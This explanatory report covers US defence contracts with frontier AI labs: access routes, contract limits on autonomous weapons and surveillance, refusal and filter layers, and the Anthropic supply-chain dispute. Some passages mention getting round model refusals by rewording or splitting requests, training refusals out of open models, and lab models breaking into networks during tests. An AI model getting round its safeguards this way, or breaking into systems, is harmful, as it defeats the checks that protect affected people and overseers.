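# Frontier AI labs and defence departments: effects on military capability and on the timing of public model releases

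## What do AI labs do for defence departments, and how did the work begin?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, won contracts with the US Department of Defense (DoD) in mid-2025. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since that year, now offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Staff use them on unclassified networks for paperwork, planning documents and policy questions. Analysts and planners have reportedly used them on secret networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Part of the department also examines some new models before their public release. The purchases bear on what armed forces gain from AI, and the examinations bear on whether the public has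 to wait for new models.

Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief written for the US Congress, define frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models that a developer pretrains on large datasets and that customers can put to many uses. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model when a competitor releases a better one, which is a practical worry for a military buyer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, complained in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind.

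### Two kinds of access

*Purchase access* is a defence body's use of a model under contract for its own work. An example is a clerk filling in a travel form with a military edition of ChatGPT. The public already has a similar product, and the clerk's use did not delay its release. *Pre-release access* is a government body's use of a model before its public release, to test it or to prepare for it. An example is government testers probing an unreleased model for hacking ability, which could delay its release.

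The DoD is a customer of the labs and also tests their advanced models through the National Security Agency (NSA), its agency for intercepting foreign communications and protecting government networks. The NSA runs this voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

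The two roles can be hard to tell apart from outside. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model. Harris and Cho write that Anthropic had given about 50 partners a preview of Mythos and withheld it from everyone else because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. "Using" the model could mean testing it, defending networks with it or attacking with it, and the agency's role would be different in each case.

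### Classified networks and Impact Levels

The government keeps a classified network apart from the public internet and has approved it for secret information. A model used there has to run on machines inside the network, because users cannot reach a company's website from it. The DoD grades cloud systems by Impact Level, a set of security classifications under the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

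Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). IL6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Its exact scope is therefore less clear, although the department uses the term in press releases.

### How the companies came to take military work

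The argument over AI companies' defence work predates chatbots. In 2018 Google had a contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense effort to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning. After an outcry, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, recounts this history.

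OpenAI also had a ban until 10 January 2024. Its usage policies listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the forbidden activities with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the old policy with the new one, which dropped the general ban on military work but kept a rule against harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example.

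OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. It told customers at the top of its *Usage policies* that it had made the rules more readable and added guidance for particular services. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national-security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update would provide the clarity "to have these discussions". Felix's explanation accounts for more of the change, because OpenAI could have made the list more readable without removing an item from it.

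Outside experts saw early on that the new wording could permit more military work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risk of military use, told The Intercept that the company had moved from a rule about safety towards one about compliance with the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a legal standard would permit it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought that a rule covering only weapons still allowed work on the systems around them, such as command and control. Two years later, the Pentagon demanded lawfulness as the standard from its suppliers.

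OpenAI has since restored some limits. Its *Usage Policies* (2025) bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security without human review. In July 2026 the company published separate principles for national-security work. A later notice, *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, adds those principles and their approval requirements to the general rules.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. Also in 2024, after 18 months of work, Microsoft gave the US intelligence community an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a government-only network without internet access. About 10,000 people could try it, according to *Anthropic releases custom AI chatbot for classified spy work*.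 Because Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed GPT-4 there, Anthropic may well have been the first lab to deploy its own model on such a network, but it is not clear that its model was the first in use on one.

By June 2025 Anthropic was making models, called Claude Gov, specifically for US national security customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported that agencies had already deployed the models when Anthropic announced them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was also the first to provide custom models to these customers and the first to deploy models at the National Laboratories.

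Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots to establish that the company had removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, from its AI principles. Google also removed its pledge on surveillance, according to the AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). When asked about the change, Google pointed to a blog post which argued that democracies should lead in AI development. The Office of Senator Markey observed in a letter to the company that the post's closest reference to the change was a commitment to "pursue AI responsibly". Like OpenAI, Google had rewritten a web page without saying what it had removed, and reporters pointed out the omission.

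### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a contract with OpenAI, and in July it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). The department may spend up to $200 million under each of the four contracts, but it has not promised to spend that much.

CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", sequences of tasks that a model carries out with some independence. It did not say for which missions, as Albon (2025) pointed out at the time in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic gave more detail about its own award, a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a form of contract that lets the department bypass much of ordinary procurement law. The company agreed to build prototypes and fine-tune them on DoD data (train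 them further for particular tasks), to work out with defence experts how adversaries might misuse AI, and to exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department.

It is difficult to establish how much money has changed hands. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending, an $18,960 award from the State Department. A defence agreement worth up to $200 million can evidently be missing from that database. The sums are also small for the labs. Spread over two years, the full $200 million would have come to $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, so the fee alone doesn't explain well why a lab would want the work.

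### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a web portal where its personnel can chat with commercial models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced the portal in a message to the workforce (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). War Department (2025) presented Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models, and Google Cloud (2025) described the service as open to three million people for unclassified work at IL5.

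Officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Claude was never added, because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. OpenAI expected to add ChatGPT in "early July" 2026 (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but it went live on 31 August, alongside Grok. The public had been able to use ChatGPT since late 2022. On this route the armed forces get a product later than the public does, which bears on whether serving military customers delays public releases.

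The military edition, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a recurring job). Vincent reports that the department intends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that sends people to work alongside soldiers and builds tools for them on GenAI.mil and other platforms, including an agent for cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division.

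GenAI.mil has many users, but the usage figures give little indication of how heavily they rely on it. In its May 2026 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department reported that over 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and entered "tens of millions of prompts". Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the number of users at almost 1.7 million by early July. The May figures work out to roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person over the five months, or at most three or four a week, though this average surely hides some heavy users among many who used it only once or twice.

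The department also claimed that the platform had hundreds of thousands of agents. But an official with access to it told Vincent in September that "I can't build agents" there, and that GenAI.mil had no API (the connection through which other software calls a model) and could not work inside an email inbox. The two accounts seem to conflict, perhaps because permissions differ between users or because the department defines "agent" more broadly than the official does. The same official pays privately for Claude and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems.

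### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put commercial AI on the classified IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". It named seven companies in the morning: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, which is why some reports, such as Noury's, list seven companies and others list eight.

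These companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX build models, and SpaceX's xAI business makes Grok. Reflection is a newer start-up backed by the chip designer NVIDIA. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and said the department had also sought open-source suppliers to avoid depending on any one partner.

An agreement of this kind does not mean that a working system is in place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details. The department did not say when the models would be available on classified networks or how much, if anything, it was paying.

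Anthropic was absent because the department had designated it a supply-chain risk after it insisted on two limits to military use. Its models had been running on those networks for nearly two years, so the new suppliers had existing work to take over. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of that work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

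### How a model reaches a military user

AI labs seldom supply their models directly to military users. The lab trains the model and sometimes makes a special edition, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A cloud provider, Amazon Web Services in the case of Claude Gov, supplies computers that meet the security rules for the relevant Impact Level. An integrator then builds the model into software for a particular job. Palantir, a data-analysis company, did this for Claude on classified networks, where the model formed part of the Maven toolkit. Before the system can run, the department must grant an authority to operate, its formal approval for a system on a given network. Analysts can then query the model through Maven.

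The chain is shorter for Gemini on GenAI.mil, where Google is both developer and cloud provider and the department owns the portal. In 2025, CDAO listed other ways to access models. Staff at the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense could use several models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, while other users had access to models inside data platforms such as Advana and Maven Smart System.

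Because the integrator's software sits between the user and the model, the department can switch models without replacing the software. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude months before September. It is less clear how much control the developer keeps over a deployed model, which became an issue in Anthropic's court case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

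The department has not settled how commercial suppliers should get onto its classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that Michael ordered a study of the question on 27 October 2026, almost six months after the announcement of the eight agreements. An advisory board is to examine how suppliers obtain authorisation, network access and user accounts, what physical facilities they need, and whether one security approval could serve several military departments and intelligence organisations. It will also examine whether the purchasing regulations suit commercial services. The board had until 26 November to begin and has twelve months to finish, so suppliers will probably be working with the present arrangements through most of 2027.

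### Outside the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body in the science and technology department, evaluates frontier systems in areas critical to national security and public safety. Harris and Cho note that in December 2025 it reported "vulnerabilities in every system" it had tested. Britain thus keeps this work outside its defence ministry, whereas the US defence department, through the NSA, is both customer and examiner.

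American labs also work with allied governments. OpenAI lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast. Helping to defend networks is narrower than supplying a model for intelligence analysis or operational planning, and the list does not show that those countries' armed forces have bought such a model.

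C4ISRNET, the trade publication that carried Albon's report, reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models, without a defence contract, to train AI systems for defence purposes. If the report is right, a foreign military can benefit from American models because they are commercially available, and delaying a public release would affect such militaries as well as ordinary customers. The report doesn't show how much the Chinese military relies on Chinese models. The Pentagon's contracts also don't show the terms on which British or French forces buy.

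## What do the contracts forbid, and what enforces the limits?

A lab that supplies the American military can limit the use of its model in four ways. It can write limits into the contract, rely on its general usage policy, train the model and its filters to refuse certain requests, or keep control of the machines that run the model. Contracts and policies only prohibit uses, while refusals and control over deployment can prevent them. On a classified network, enforcement depends largely on how much the company can see of the military's use of its model.

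### The four layers

Neither side can change *contract terms* alone. If the department broke one, the company could end the contract or go to court. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's account of its February deal for classified networks, mentions termination as the remedy and adds that OpenAI doesn't expect to need it. But a company may never learn of a breach unless the contract also gives it access to logs or puts its staff on site.

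A *usage policy* is a set of rules that the company writes and can change at will, as OpenAI did in 2024 and Google in 2025. The military has to follow it only if the contract requires this. The policy probably matters most before there is a contract, when a company is choosing which work to accept. In February 2026, Google left a Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Once a model is running on a classified network, the employees who apply the policy may lack the clearance to check whether anyone is breaking it.

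*Refusals and filters* work inside the product. OpenAI (2026) says its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, is meant to prevent them from assisting critical harms such as violence, terrorism and mass domestic surveillance. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block them or flag them for review. Refusals are useful on a classified network because they work even when nobody at the company is watching. Users can sometimes get around refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless, and the company would need the logs to notice this.

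Usually only the developer can alter a model's refusals and filters. But Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Information's account of the contract, as summarised in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that customers can inspect and modify NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, so the department could presumably train refusals out of them without asking NVIDIA.

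*Control over deployment* covers who hosts the model, who can see its use, and who can update or withdraw it. OpenAI says it serves its models to the department only from the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" (the safeguards around the model, including classifiers) and keeps security-cleared employees involved. It claims it can therefore "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic seems to have had a similar arrangement for Claude Gov. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that this arrangement included refusals, classifiers and on-site engineers who could monitor queries, but he does not know whether the contract guaranteed that monitoring or the department merely tolerated it.

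A company may see little of how the military uses its technology. More than 600 Google employees argued in an open letter that Google's representatives cannot know how it is used in classified work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A few cleared engineers might have known more than their chief executive, but secrecy rules could have kept them from telling him. OpenAI accepted in its July 2026 principles for national-security work that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, although it had claimed in February that it could verify compliance.

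### "All lawful uses" and named exclusions

The department wants to remove the usage-policy layer. Its AI strategy memo of January 2026, as quoted by longform.social, promotes models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and contract language allowing "any lawful use". Under this standard, the military may use a model for anything the law permits. A *named exclusion*, by contrast, rules out a particular use even if it is lawful.

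OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms of this kind, as did Google, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused them. Some of the companies that accepted also say that their contracts contain exclusions. An exclusion that covers only what the law already forbids does not narrow "all lawful uses". It may still be worth having, because it makes an unlawful use a breach of contract as well, so the company can terminate the contract without waiting for a prosecutor or a court to act.

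The companies have disclosed very different amounts of their terms, and none has published a whole contract.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use to "independently direct" them where law or department policy "requires human control" | Not to be "intentionally used" for surveillance of US persons | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
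| Google | "Not intended" for them "without appropriate human oversight" | "Not intended" for mass surveillance | Google adjusts filters at the government's request |
| xAI | Accepted "any lawful purpose"; no exclusion known | No exclusion known | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic (2025 contract) | Reportedly barred without a human in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike | Mass surveillance reportedly barred | Anthropic ran its own refusals and classifiers |

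Google's exclusions are the most weakly worded of the three sets. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" only signals that a use is unwelcome, so the department could go ahead without breaching the contract. The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's spokesperson said the company still held that AI should not be used for either of the excluded uses without appropriate human oversight.

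Anthropic's exclusions look the strongest, but the text of its 2025 terms on weapons and surveillance is not public, so this judgement relies on second-hand accounts.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on department policy, mainly DoD Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but they must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. OpenAI's contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment.

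A commander can exercise human judgement in this sense by choosing the area, duration and type of target, then launching a weapon that finds its own targets within those bounds, so the judgement doesn't have to come just before the shot. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, likewise said that "appropriate human oversight" in Google's contract doesn't necessarily put a person between identifying a target and the order to fire. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, just as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

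The public summary of OpenAI's red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", is broader than the clause behind it. The clause bars the technology from independently directing such weapons only where law or policy requires human control, and the directive does not rule out weapons that select targets themselves. OpenAI's July principles are closer to the directive than to the summary. They say that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people make informed decisions about target types, time, area and other constraints. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) nevertheless says that the February restrictions are consistent with the principles and that both apply to its Pentagon work.

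OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, and the company's contract covers only models in the cloud. That limit makes it hard to put an OpenAI model inside a drone that has to work without a connection. It does less to prevent a cloud model from choosing targets in advance and passing them to a drone that runs on other software.

### Where the law is silent or can change

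Surveillance is the clearest example of how much the word "lawful" can allow. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches without a warrant, but agencies have taken the view that they may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought records of Americans' movements from commercial sources, with its own lawyers' approval. When someone on X asked whether OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon analyse such data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national-security work, replied that the department had "no legal authority to do this". But a declassified intelligence report from 2022 had already described the practice.

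Language models make this gap more important. Location records, browsing histories and public posts were once of limited use in bulk because analysts could read only so much of them. A model could combine them into files on very large numbers of people. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* reports that Amodei refused "all lawful use" partly on the grounds that current law leaves loopholes for surveillance.

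OpenAI announced additional contract wording on 2 March, after criticism of the first version. Under the new wording, the department "understands" the contract to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This appears to exclude some uses that the department considers lawful, which is a real gain over "all lawful uses". OpenAI also said that the department had agreed not to use OpenAI's services in intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement.

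Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long held that they may lawfully collect Americans' communications while targeting foreigners, which they call "incidental" collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that such wording would let the department do as it liked and then claim it hadn't meant to. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published clauses do leave "surveillance" undefined.

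The clauses also protect only Americans and people in the United States. An OpenAI employee wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that he was glad the company would not be working with the department's intelligence agencies for now, partly because he worried that the contract did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

The law can also change during a contract. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes three changes in a single month. President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an important legal basis for spying on foreigners' communications, lapsed when Congress could not agree to renew it, although agencies expected to continue under existing certifications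 until March 2027. The Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they compel Google to hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. Legal changes can restrict the government, as that ruling did. But the Pentagon writes its own weapons policy, so if a supplier's limits follow that policy, the Pentagon can change them.

OpenAI says it has dealt with this problem because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this claim. The sentence about testing gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and a court could read that to mean whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle the matter.

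### What the contract records revealed

In September 2026 The Intercept published two articles based on more than 400 pages of contract records, which it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. Most of the records concern the 2025 prototype contracts, and they show a closer working relationship than the announcements had suggested.

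All four contracts included the exchange of data and feedback that Anthropic had announced for its own award. The department could give the labs test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would predict where the technology was heading and comment on the department's AI strategy. They also agreed to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis, and to forecast the risks of their own future models. The stated purpose included the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

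Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, thought this language cast doubt on the labs' red lines, because companies that had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" later claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons. The contradiction is less clear than she suggests. An autonomous system can be an unarmed drone or a program that patches computers, so the phrase does not show that any lab built a weapon. According to the records, the labs did agree to help adapt their models to military work.

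An amended OpenAI contract of 27 February contains more about enforcement. It provides for company engineers who can work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. This section may contain the monitoring rights OpenAI described in public, or may give oversight to the department. The records the government released on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, where one would expect to find such a section.

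### "Minimal refusal rates"

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract version numbered P00003. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the page was an early draft from the department and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase before signing. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the newsroom to disregard that confirmation. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a department representative later said the phrase was not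 in any active contract. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

Both accounts could be true if the draft and the final version had the same number. The signature of 6 February would then prove that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not that it agreed to this wording. The government could settle the question by releasing the signed text. Either way, the department asked for such a model, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the phrase.

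Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* points out that the records do not specify which requests should meet few refusals. The records also contain no measurement of how often a military model refuses, so they do not show how permissive a model OpenAI delivered. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase about few refusals probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since a model trained for the public may refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal officer, and a military customer would reasonably want fewer refusals of that kind. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it was not providing "guardrails off" models, which would rule out a model with no safeguards but not one that refuses much less than ChatGPT does.

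Contract templates that the department issued on 20 October 2026 give it another way to ask about safeguards. They can require vendors to disclose their usage policies and the controls that shape a model's output, and to answer within 15 business days when the department complains about a response, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The templates concern factual accuracy and political neutrality rather than weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) adds that the White House rules behind them do not cover national-security systems, so the templates may not apply to classified networks.

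### A request to rank strike targets

Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks a model to rank 40 sites in an enemy country as possible targets for an airstrike. An officer will look at the ranking before anyone attacks.

The contracts would probably allow this request. Armed forces may lawfully attack military targets, so it falls within "all lawful uses". OpenAI's exclusion covers models that independently direct weapons or take over decisions that a human must approve, but the officer still makes the decision in this case. Google's wording calls for appropriate human oversight, which the officer provides. Even Anthropic's 2025 terms, as thezvi describes them, excluded only weapons without a human in the chain.

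OpenAI's principles would not forbid the request either. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", but a system that automates substantial parts of it requires "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers are to consider the system's role in targeting, how close it comes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI conducts this review when it considers a system or a partnership, so nobody at the company would necessarily review the analyst's list.

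A military edition's refusals are harder to predict. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help select targets for strikes, according to TechRadar. If a defence department bought a model to help analysts select targets, the developer would have to relax that refusal for the model to be of much use. No public test shows whether OpenAI or Google has done so.

How a request that may breach a contract's limits is handled depends on who controls the deployment. OpenAI says its own classifiers could flag the request and a cleared employee could look into it. If a Google filter blocked the request, the government could ask Google to change the filter. If the department ran an open model on its own machines, the supplier would have no role in handling the request and would probably never learn of it.

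If the officer in the example approves all 40 rankings in a minute, every contract term is still satisfied on paper, because a human made the decision. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that reviewers may defer to a system's output or have too little time to assess it, and calls for human judgement that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". An AI company could detect rushed approvals only if it could see the software officers use to approve targets, which an integrator such as Palantir usually supplies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that Congress guarantee the human operator at least five seconds to process a decision. Five seconds would prevent purely automatic approval but is too short to check whether a building is a barracks or a school.

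### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money and courts can hear challenges, but the public cannot vote out a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will carry out a lawful order. A supplier with a veto could in effect make military policy and change it by revising its own rules. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In its principles, the company rejects rule-setting by "a small group of private actors", and Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses its technology.

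The argument would be stronger if public bodies did more to oversee military AI. Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing safeguards for it. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians, and that compliance with the laws of war is often hidden from Congress and the public. OpenAI says it supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In August, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, it announced help for public bodies that oversee AI in national security, though those bodies would then learn about the technology from one of the companies that sell it.

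The companies reply that they know better than generals how their models fail, because they have seen them invent facts or follow misleading instructions across millions of uses. The 2025 contracts acknowledge this expertise by crediting the labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" that can help the department avoid "strategic surprise". The Brennan Center doubts that the Pentagon has the data to monitor proprietary systems properly. Khlaaf objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the risks of its own product, and that labs whose models recently broke into other companies' networks during tests are poor candidates to design the guardrails. She would prefer independent assessors.

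A supplier's knowledge of how its models fail is a good reason to keep today's models from directing weapons. The danger there is that the model makes a mistake, so the supplier could reasonably lift the limit once testing showed that the model was reliable. That knowledge gives almost no support to a ban on domestic surveillance, where a model that works perfectly would be more dangerous than one that fails. A company that insists on such a ban is making a judgement about civil liberties, on which its engineers have no special authority. The best argument for letting it do so is that a seller may decline work it thinks wrong, especially while Congress has left the question open.

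## What happens when a lab refuses the military's terms?

Anthropic wanted to decline two kinds of military work and keep the rest. The Department of Defense (DoD) ended the whole relationship and tried to stop its other contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on emails, memos and sworn statements. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of the company under a different law, and in early October the department announced that it had stopped using Claude.

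### The two exceptions

Anthropic and the department began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The department told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The military already had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. According to Lin, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

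Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, saying in February that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for them and would endanger American troops and civilians, as Harris and Cho recount. It objected to surveillance mainly on rights grounds. Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

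Anthropic could not enforce either exception by technical means or turn Claude off, so the dispute was about a promise in a contract. The California court found that the company could not see the military's prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. The court's account contradicts the commentator thezvi's earlier report that company engineers could monitor queries, and it is more reliable because it relies on sworn statements that the government did not rebut.

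### From the deadline to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later held against the government the inconsistency of threatening to treat Anthropic either as a threat to national security or as essential to it.

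Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the DoD and other agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred any company that sold to the military from using Claude, even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

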